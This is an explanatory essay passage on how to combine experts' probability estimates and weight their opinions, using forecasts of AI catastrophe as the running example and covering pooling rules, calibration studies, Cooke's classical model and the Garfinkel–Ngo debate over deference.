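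Textbooks often describe logarithmic pooling as taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the geometric means are 0.029 for catastrophe and 0.780 for no catastrophe, so the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.029/(0.029 + 0.780), or again 3.6%.

The rules give such different results here because the experts' estimates differ so much. For comparison, Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear war, which ranged from 0.39% to 2.21%, and got 1.1%. The geometric mean of odds would have given 0.84%.

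### When one expert is right and nobody knows which

The average is correct if exactly one of the three experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The right probability is then equally likely to be 0.1%, 5% or 50%, which makes 18.4% overall. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives this as its main positive argument for the average. The same reasoning applies to one person who is unsure which of several models of the future is right.

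Averages also total 100% when each expert's probabilities do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecasts of 339 experts, mostly as medians, but for this reason it uses averages where the experts had to divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The medians in AI Impacts' survey, by contrast, added up to only 75%.

The main complaint about the average is that the highest answers dominate it when the event is unlikely. The expert who answered 50% contributes 16.7 of the 18.4 percentage points. If the most sceptical expert changes her answer from 0.1% to one in a million, the average falls only to 18.3%. A reader of the blog post illustrated this with a lottery. If nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten, the average is one in a hundred, which would make the ticket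 well worth buying.

The geometric mean has the opposite problem. When the sceptic moves from 0.1% to one in a million, the pooled figure drops from 3.6% to 0.37%, and if she says 0%, it drops to zero whatever the others say. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the pooled figure is undefined. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore allow geometric (or "logarithmic") pooling only when nobody gives any possible outcome a probability of zero. Dempster's rule has a similar problem in Zadeh's example of two doctors who each rule out the other's diagnosis.

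People who favour the geometric mean reply that nobody should say "one in a million" without very good evidence, so a pooled figure should respond to such a forecast. That is often true, but the size of a number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two people forecasting the next twenty tosses of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second person must know something unusual, even though 10% looks more moderate. With AI, people disagree about which claim is the surprising one. Some think a catastrophe would need a long chain of unlikely events, and others think the same of safely building something more capable than humans.

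The median protects against extreme answers in either direction. It stays at 5% if the sceptic says zero or the most worried expert moves from 50% to 99%. This makes it a sensible choice for a survey in which some people misread the question. But it also means a large minority can become far more worried without changing the published figure.

### When everybody learns the same thing

The best theoretical argument for the geometric mean concerns new evidence. Suppose an AI system fails a safety test, and all three experts agree that such a failure is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each expert then multiplies her odds of catastrophe by ten. An analyst could pool the experts' updated probabilities, or she could pool their old ones and multiply the pooled odds by ten.

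| Rule | Experts update, then analyst pools | Analyst pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.1% | 69.2% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Geometric mean, odds squared | 12.3% | 1.4% |

Statisticians call a rule *externally Bayesian* if it always gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are combined. The geometric mean has this property because multiplying every expert's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. The median has it here only because the claim has two possible answers and the number of experts is odd. Dietrich and List point out that if a rule lacks the property, someone can manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to release news.

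Lohn, whose brief for CSET recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence, instead takes external Bayesianity to mean that the order of combining the experts doesn't matter. He says that averaging lacks this property. His test compares two orders: pooling A with B and then pooling the result with C, or pooling A with C and B with C and then pooling the two results. But averaging passes this test too, and the two rules differ instead in how they handle new evidence. With the three experts in our example, averaging gives 26.3% both ways, and the geometric mean gives 7.9% both ways. Each figure differs from that rule's original answer because C, the expert at 50%, now has half the weight.

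The average's failure may not be a flaw. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. The newspaper reports that she did. The racegoer who expected this now has the better record, so it seems fair to trust him more about today's race. A theorem by Howard Raiffa shows that pooling first and updating afterwards does this, because it has the same effect as giving each expert a new weight, proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert had given to the evidence.

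Suppose the system had a 50% chance of failing the safety test if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. Before the test, the three experts would then have put the probability of failure at 5.0%, 7.3% and 27.5%. After the failure, their weights change from a third each to 13%, 18% and 69%, and the weighted average of their new opinions is the 69.2% in the table. This is the correct result if one of the three is right and nobody knows which, because the failure is also evidence about who is right. If the analyst instead resets the weights to a third each after the failure, she ignores that evidence and gets 42.1%.

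### Dividing up the outcomes

The geometric mean has a weakness that the average does not have. Suppose two experts both give 50% to a benign outcome but disagree about how likely the other outcomes are.

| | Benign | Disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Second expert | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Geometric pool of three outcomes | 51.5% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

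Both experts gave "benign" a probability of 50%. The geometric pool is also 50% if an analyst asks only about "benign" and "not benign", but it is 51.5% if she asks about all three outcomes. The average is 50% however she divides the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew use the same numbers for light rain, heavy rain and no rain.

A rule has the *marginalization* property if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. If a rule lacks this property, whoever writes a questionnaire can change the pooled probability of a benign outcome by splitting the bad outcomes into more categories. The analyst could instead pool the odds of each outcome separately without rescaling the results, but then the probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which three experts each assign 50% to a different one of three outcomes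 and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each outcome should be a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5%.

Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that marginalization requires the pooled probability of any event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that same event. Dietrich and List think this is unreasonable for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind". An analyst who knows what each expert thinks about snow and about wind has no reason to use only each expert's probability for the combination. The same objection might apply to "extinction or disempowerment".

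Suppose there are more than two possible outcomes, and an analyst wants the pooled probability of each event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and to match theirs whenever they all agree. A theorem from 1980–81 shows that she must then use a weighted average with the same weights for every event. She can't give a virologist more weight on plagues and a computer scientist more weight on AI, because the pooled probabilities might not obey the rules of probability.

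Albert Madansky had already proved in 1964 that a weighted average is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight. Together, the two theorems mean that no rule can satisfy marginalization, respect for unanimity and external Bayesianity unless it follows one expert alone. Christian Genest and James Zidek compared many requirements like these in a 1986 review. Dietrich and List conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. They think the average can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but that it doesn't make proper use of the experts' information. To use that information, they recommend the geometric mean when the experts share all of it, and multiplication when each has her own.

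None of these rules preserves independence either. Suppose two experts both think that building advanced AI and losing control of it are independent events. The first gives each event 20%, so her probability for both is 4%. The second gives each 80%, so hers is 64%. Averaging their final answers gives 34%, but averaging each step first gives 50% for each and 25% for both. People who pool opinions about a chain of events therefore have to decide whether to pool the steps or the final answers.

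### When experts know different things

All the rules except extremizing keep the pooled probability of a yes-or-no claim between the lowest and highest answers, which can be a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, but most people would say she should become more confident, since a second doctor has confirmed her judgement.

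Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two forecasters each run an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If both tests are positive, each forecaster says 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both results would be more confident than either forecaster, because they would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The average and the geometric mean both stay at 80%, but squaring the pooled odds gives the correct 16 to 1.

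If both forecasters had read the result of the same test, the right combined probability would be 80%, and squaring the odds would count that result twice. The squared rule did so badly in the safety test table for the same reason. All three experts multiplied their odds by ten, so the rule multiplied the combined odds by a hundred, as if the test result were a hundred times more likely if catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

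Extremizing is therefore a compromise between two cases. If experts share all their evidence, the right power is 1, which leaves the geometric mean unchanged. If their evidence is entirely separate and the starting probability is 50%, the right power is the number of experts, and the rule becomes what Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling. Multiplicative pooling would give about one in 19,000 for the three experts. Squaring treats the three as if they had only as much evidence as two experts whose evidence is entirely separate.

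The starting probability also matters a great deal. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who have separate evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, both have found evidence against the claim, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, both have found evidence in favour, and the combined answer is 50%. An analyst should therefore move the pooled figure away from the starting probability, which may not be 50%. If b is the log odds of the starting probability and m is the average of the experts' log odds, the corrected formula is

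log O = b + a(m − b).

With a = 2, it has a dramatic effect on the three experts.

| Shared starting probability | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 12.2% |

The usual form of extremizing pushes every probability below 50% towards zero. For a rare event, this is the wrong direction if the experts started out thinking the event even less likely than they do now. Nobody knows whether AI experts share a starting probability, or what it is if they do. They have also mostly read the same papers, which is a reason to keep the extremizing power close to 1. But some have private information, such as employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased systems, so the right power may not be exactly 1.

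### Averaging calibrated forecasters

The example of the two tests also helps explain why the average of two perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uncalibrated. In that example, when the two forecasters' average is 80%, the claim comes true 94% of the time.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average that gives positive weight to two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. This holds even if one forecaster is better informed than the other. Suppose one runs the test and the other always says 50%, which is also calibrated. When the test is positive, their average is 65%, but the claim comes true 80% of the time.

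A later paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions*, by Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), extends the result from yes-or-no events to quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, and shows that the averaged forecast is too spread out, meaning that it expresses too much uncertainty. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the problem grows as the forecasters differ more. So although a deliberately varied panel helps an average that predicts a single quantity, it can make an averaged probability less confident than it should be.

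Averages nevertheless have a good record. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1993 finding that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more elaborate methods. Gneiting and Ranjan's explanation is that real forecasters are often overconfident, and averaging partly corrects this by making the forecast less confident. The theorem about calibrated forecasters is therefore a weaker argument against averaging AI experts' probabilities than it may seem, because nobody has shown that these experts are calibrated about catastrophe.

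Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then adjust the result with a curve fitted to past outcomes. If events with an average forecast of 80% have happened 94% of the time, the curve turns 80% into 94%. Fitting the curve requires a long list of similar forecasts with known outcomes, and no such list exists for AI catastrophe.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The first is the separate evidence already described. The second is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster who ought to say 2% can err by many points upwards but only two downwards, so careless errors pull the average towards the middle. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 98% because she misread the question, the average is 11.6%, the geometric mean of odds is 4.3%, and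 the median is still 2%. Extremizing therefore partly corrects for noise, and an analyst who uses the median needs less extremizing. Baron and colleagues extremize by raising the odds to a power, as defined above.

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of pooling about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the average or the median, and extremizing it, by raising it to a power greater than 1, improved the scores further. The best power was between 1.16 and 3.92.

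Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds, compared ways of combining forecasts on 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The scores below weight recent forecasts more heavily, and lower is better on both measures.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
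| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean, power 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Power near 1.73, moving away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Saying 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The winning method starts from 36% because 36% of these questions came out "yes". The power it uses comes from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who worked out how far to extremize if each extra expert adds less new information than the last. For large groups, the power approaches the square root of three, about 1.73. With a starting point of 50%, the method scored 0.111 and 0.351, no better than the simple power of 1.55.

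These results favour the geometric mean over the average and give some support to extremizing. But Sevilla chose the power of 1.55 because it did best on these same questions, and he could know the 36% only after they had resolved. Another analyst tried a power of 2.5 on 847 of the site's questions. It hardly changed the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely. He suspected that extremizing had helped mainly because Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, which they later corrected.

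The choice of rule also mattered less than the weights. Without the extra weight for recent forecasts, the geometric mean's Brier score was 0.130, worse than the weighted average's 0.122. When forecasts aren't extreme, the rules give nearly the same results. In a 1978 study by David Seaver, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general knowledge questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the average and the geometric mean did about equally well.

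None of this shows how to combine answers of 0.1%, 5% and 50% about a catastrophe. More than a third of the Metaculus questions came out "yes", so they were generally not about rare events. The data also recorded forecasts only between 1% and 99%, so an expert's answer of 0.1% could not be entered.

Average Brier scores are also a poor guide to accuracy for probabilities near zero. If an event's true probability is 3.6%, a forecaster who says 0.14% is wrong by a factor of about 26, yet her expected Brier score is only 0.0012 worse than if she had said 3.6%. A rule could be that far off on every rare event and still get the best average score by doing slightly better on ordinary questions. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, but it would take many rare events to show which rule handles them best, and 899 questions about events with a true probability of 0.1% would produce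 only about one.

Over the range of powers that Satopää and colleagues found, the three experts' pooled probability of catastrophe falls from 2.2%, at a power of 1.16, to about one in 390,000, at a power of 3.92.

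## Whose opinion should count for more

An analyst who uses a weighted pooling rule has to choose the weights, and the choice can matter as much as the rule. In the earlier example of three experts who answered 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the equally weighted average was 18.4%. Giving the sceptic 80% of the weight and the others 10% each lowers the average to 5.6%, while giving the most worried expert 80% instead raises it to 40.5%. The analyst could treat everyone alike, favour people of high standing, or favour those who have done well on test questions. She could also judge the experts' arguments and give less attention to who made them.

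### Counting heads

The best argument for giving everyone's opinion equal weight is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the group grows. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 members, it is right about 98% of the time. A crowd of mediocre judges can therefore be right more often than one very good judge. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

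The theorem's conclusion can fail because people influence one another. Suppose a million judges each copy the same leader 20% of the time and otherwise decide alone, and that everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each judge has only a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of being right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The leader is wrong 40% of the time, so the majority is right about 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge.

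For numerical estimates, statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of experts. If n experts make errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging their estimates helps only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. The denominator is called the design effect and comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 100/30.7, or about three.

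| Experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors, no matter how many experts the analyst adds. Nobody knows r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to be near zero, since the experts have mostly read the same papers.

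Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. If an analyst holds fixed whatever the experts have in common, such as the papers they have all read, the experts' remaining errors may be independent. But if those papers are misleading, each expert may be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding experts then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

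Open letters are the most visible headcounts in the debate about AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. It collected more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, a British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity.

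Such letters can show that a concern has spread beyond a few outsiders, which was news to many people in 2023, but they are poor evidence about probabilities. Nobody knows how many people read each letter and declined to sign, and many signed partly because of who had already signed. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and someone who gives it 90% could both endorse the sentence about a global priority.

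### When agreement adds evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of the two (including their degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their past record.

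Goldman's main warning about counting how many people agree concerns a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they always agree with him, but their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman proved this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose, for example, that an expert would warn of danger with 60% probability if advanced AI is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Suppose a follower then repeats 80% of her warnings without checking them. The probability that both give a warning is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if AI is dangerous and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it isn't, so the two warnings together still multiply the odds by 3.

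The result changes if the other person can catch a mistake. A colleague who examines the expert's reasons might agree with 80% of her correct warnings but only 40% of her mistaken ones. The ratio is then 0.48/0.08 = 6. His agreement adds evidence even if he has done no research of his own, as long as he is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong.

A small group can provide more evidence than a large one if its members are more reliable and check one another's work. Goldman, for example, wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. In the AI debate, both the worried and the unworried have well-known leaders, and an outsider can't easily tell how many of the people who agree with them have checked the reasoning.

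### Weighting by standing

People who understand a subject are usually the best judges of who else understands it. Degrees, professorships and prizes record their judgements in a form novices can use, which is the best reason to give more weight to the opinions of people with high standing.

Experts agree about who has high standing, but the evidence that standing predicts accuracy is weak. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops for 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The participants rated themselves and one another, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, and were close even in groups where most people had only heard one another's one-minute introductions. But after discussion, the correlation between a person's peer rating and the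 size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 (negative means better-regarded people did better), and none of the six correlations was statistically significant. The group's average answer was usually about as accurate as the best-regarded member's, or more accurate.

The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants each, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. In four of the six, the better-regarded people did at least somewhat better after discussion. Other results are mixed too. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people on natural resource management. Title, age and employer made no clear difference, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience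 when people predicted which research findings would hold up. But the more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

Burgman and colleagues also note that experts generally do better than lay people within their own field. Standing therefore seems more useful for telling experts from the public than for ranking the experts. They add that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. People forecasting an AI catastrophe don't get that kind of feedback.

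It is also unclear whose expertise is relevant. Whether advanced AI will be benign depends on how capable it becomes, whether its designers can control it, whether companies and governments use those controls, and how much damage a failure would do. People who train AI models know most about capability and control. A historian of arms races or a specialist in infrastructure may know more about the other two, and nobody has recognised expertise in the whole question.

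Experts' interests also make it harder to decide whose opinion should count for more. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they work for, which gives them a reason to believe that the technology is safe and to describe it as extremely powerful. Safety researchers have interests too, because their grants and influence depend on others taking the risk seriously.

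People choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, while most philosophers don't, and few people would treat the specialists' majority as strong evidence for God. People who already think AI could be catastrophic are also more likely to become safety researchers. An analyst who gives weight only to those who have studied the risk most closely will hear from a more worried group, but she can't assume that all of the extra worry comes from what they have learned.

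The three best-known pioneers of modern AI disagree about its dangers, so an expert's standing does little to settle whose opinion should count for more. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in late 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would wipe out humanity within thirty years. Bengio has turned his research towards safety. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of an AI takeover as preposterous.

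Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar credentials. Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but the three have influenced one another for decades, and LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, so their opinions are not independent. All three also have interests that could bias them. LeCun's employer was building AI, Bengio now leads a nonprofit devoted to safe AI, and each has a public reputation tied to his position. A novice can learn more from their reasons. Hinton says there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun argues that engineers will design future systems with objectives and safeguards that keep them under control. Other people can examine these claims without deciding who is the greater scientist.

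### Weighting by measured performance

Goldman thought that experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, turned this idea into a formal five-step procedure known as the classical model. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, ice sheets, nuclear safety and food-borne disease. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formulas.

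1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. She knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. One such question asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
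3. The analyst counts how many true values fell in each bin and calculates T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true values in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should be there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.
4. She calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the whole range of plausible answers that bin k covers. She averages this over the questions.
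5. She multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. She chooses the cut-off that gives this average the best score on the test questions.

Suppose three experts answer twenty questions. Each expert's 90% range is in the middle of the plausible answers and covers the share of them shown in the table.

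| | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Width of 90% range | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.55 | 44% |
| Sharper expert | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 20% | 1.15 | 56% |
| Overconfident expert | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.02% |

The sharper expert gets the most weight because her ranges are half as wide as the cautious expert's. Slightly more true values fell outside her ranges than expected, but that could easily be bad luck. The overconfident expert's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true values fell outside them when only a tenth should have, so he loses nearly all his weight even without a cut-off.

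Real experts differ at least as much. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that in 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. To test whether such gaps are due to luck, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the experts were equally skilled, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. The odds against chance producing the difference they found were at least a million to one.

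In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used Cooke's own measure, calibration times information, which may have favoured his method. The comparison also used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, asked how the method would do on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

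Researchers now use cross-validation to test whether experts who do better on test questions should get more weight. They set the weights on about 80% of the questions, score the weighted forecasts on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With more data, Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of 49. On the questions not used to set the weights, performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but their ranges were much narrower.

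This is good evidence that the weights help, although it relies on Cooke's measure and comes from his own group. Cooke and colleagues also compared how far each method's median fell from the truth. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from equal weighting of the experts' full distributions. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) likewise cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

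Calleo also points out that test questions can depend on one another, just as experts do. If several questions concern the same economy, one unexpected recession can make a well-calibrated expert wrong on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were strongly related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

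Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores, chip sales or model releases, but many of the answers would depend on the same pace of progress. An expert who knows how fast models are improving may also know little about whether people will be able to control them. Users of the classical model rarely learn the answer to their main question in other fields either, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, but they can at least test volcanologists on past eruptions, which have no equivalent for advanced AI.

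### Answers that are more popular than expected

One method tries to find the people who know most without using track records. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) suggest asking each person for their own answer and how they think others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is in fact Harrisburg. 60% say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect 85% of others to agree. The 40% who say no know about Harrisburg, but they also know that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. Only 60% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and is chosen over the majority's answer.

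The method works because people who aren't certain of the answer consider both possibilities when they predict how others will vote. If Philadelphia were the capital, nearly everyone would say yes, and if it weren't, somewhat fewer would, so they predict a share in between. The actual votes reflect only the possibility that is true, so the correct answer gets more support than predicted. This assumes that people understand roughly how opinion would differ between the two possibilities.

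MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It also made 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is "concentrated in small groups". A majority vote counts the widely known evidence repeatedly and gives the rest little influence.

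This method could suit a one-off question about AI because it doesn't need a series of questions. If 30% of researchers said that a catastrophe was more likely than not, and researchers had predicted that only 15% would, the method would select "more likely than not". But a small group can know that it is outnumbered without knowing anything else that others don't. A conspiracy theory may also have more believers than people expect. AI researchers have seen published surveys of their colleagues, and if they simply repeat those results as their predictions, no answer will be more popular than predicted, whatever the truth is. The method also selects an answer rather than giving a probability, and it was tested on questions with known answers.

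### Weighting by argument

An analyst who judges the arguments herself doesn't need to decide whom to trust, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who thought of it or how many people repeat it. She can also notice when several experts rely on the same doubtful step, which a table of their probabilities won't show.

A novice often can't tell whether an argument is sound, so Goldman suggests watching the debate for indirect signs. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick and confident answers may only show practice in debating. The arguments a reader meets can also be lopsided, because people who worry about AI spend more time looking for reasons to worry. If she counts those arguments, she may be measuring their effort.

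Most people therefore combine arguments with some deference to experts, though philosophers disagree about how to do this. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, a paper about when to trust AI systems, Lange (2025) describes the two main positions. The first is that a person should replace her own reasons with the judgement of an authority who reliably does better than she does, because mixing in her own weaker judgement makes her less accurate. The second, which Lange prefers, is that she should add the authority's judgement to her own reasons. He thinks a person should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the authority's tested field or when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and both conditions apply to experts on AI catastrophe.

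The argument over deference became heated in June 2022, when Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, had done as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could destroy humanity, and he had recently begun to say that it almost certainly would. Garfinkel agreed that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought they should give his estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length.

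Garfinkel's reason was Yudkowsky's record of predictions. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky predicted that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would by default lead to extinction. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating an AI that rapidly improved itself, whereas progress since then has required enormous computing power and data. Garfinkel thought these examples showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He admitted that he had picked them to show this and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a fuller survey. He later conceded that he had not done enough to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject.

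Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people with original ideas inevitably have mixed records. Judging people by their failures favours those who make few bold claims, because they have fewer failures to list. If everyone defers to these cautious people, who are deferring to others, the original thinkers lose their influence. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still giving his general outlook substantial weight. In support, he pointed out that much of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, had moved towards Yudkowsky's views.

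That last point is weaker than it looks. People's agreement with Yudkowsky is evidence if they moved because they had checked the arguments, but if they moved because they trusted him, they are like the guru's followers. Garfinkel suspected that deference explained part of the change. He also replied that being an unusually original thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. This seems right, and it suggests treating Yudkowsky as a source of hypotheses to investigate without adopting his near-certainty.

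Ngo thought the exact probability mattered less than Garfinkel supposed, because an estimate twice as high as it should be would change few practical decisions. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disagreed. Work to prevent an engineered plague from causing extinction is useful only if AI doesn't cause extinction first. All else equal, someone who gives AI a 50% chance of doing so should value that work 5,000 times as much as someone who gives it a 99.99% chance.

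Ngo eventually proposed asking what each outlook recommends and looking for a compromise between the recommendations, rather than averaging the probabilities. A funder might split its money between projects Yudkowsky favours and projects his critics favour. This prevents one extreme probability from deciding everything, and it allows for outlooks that agree on what to do but disagree about the odds. But the funder must still decide how much each outlook gets. As Shah pointed out, reducing one outlook's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

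## What surveys of AI experts find and how much depends on the asking

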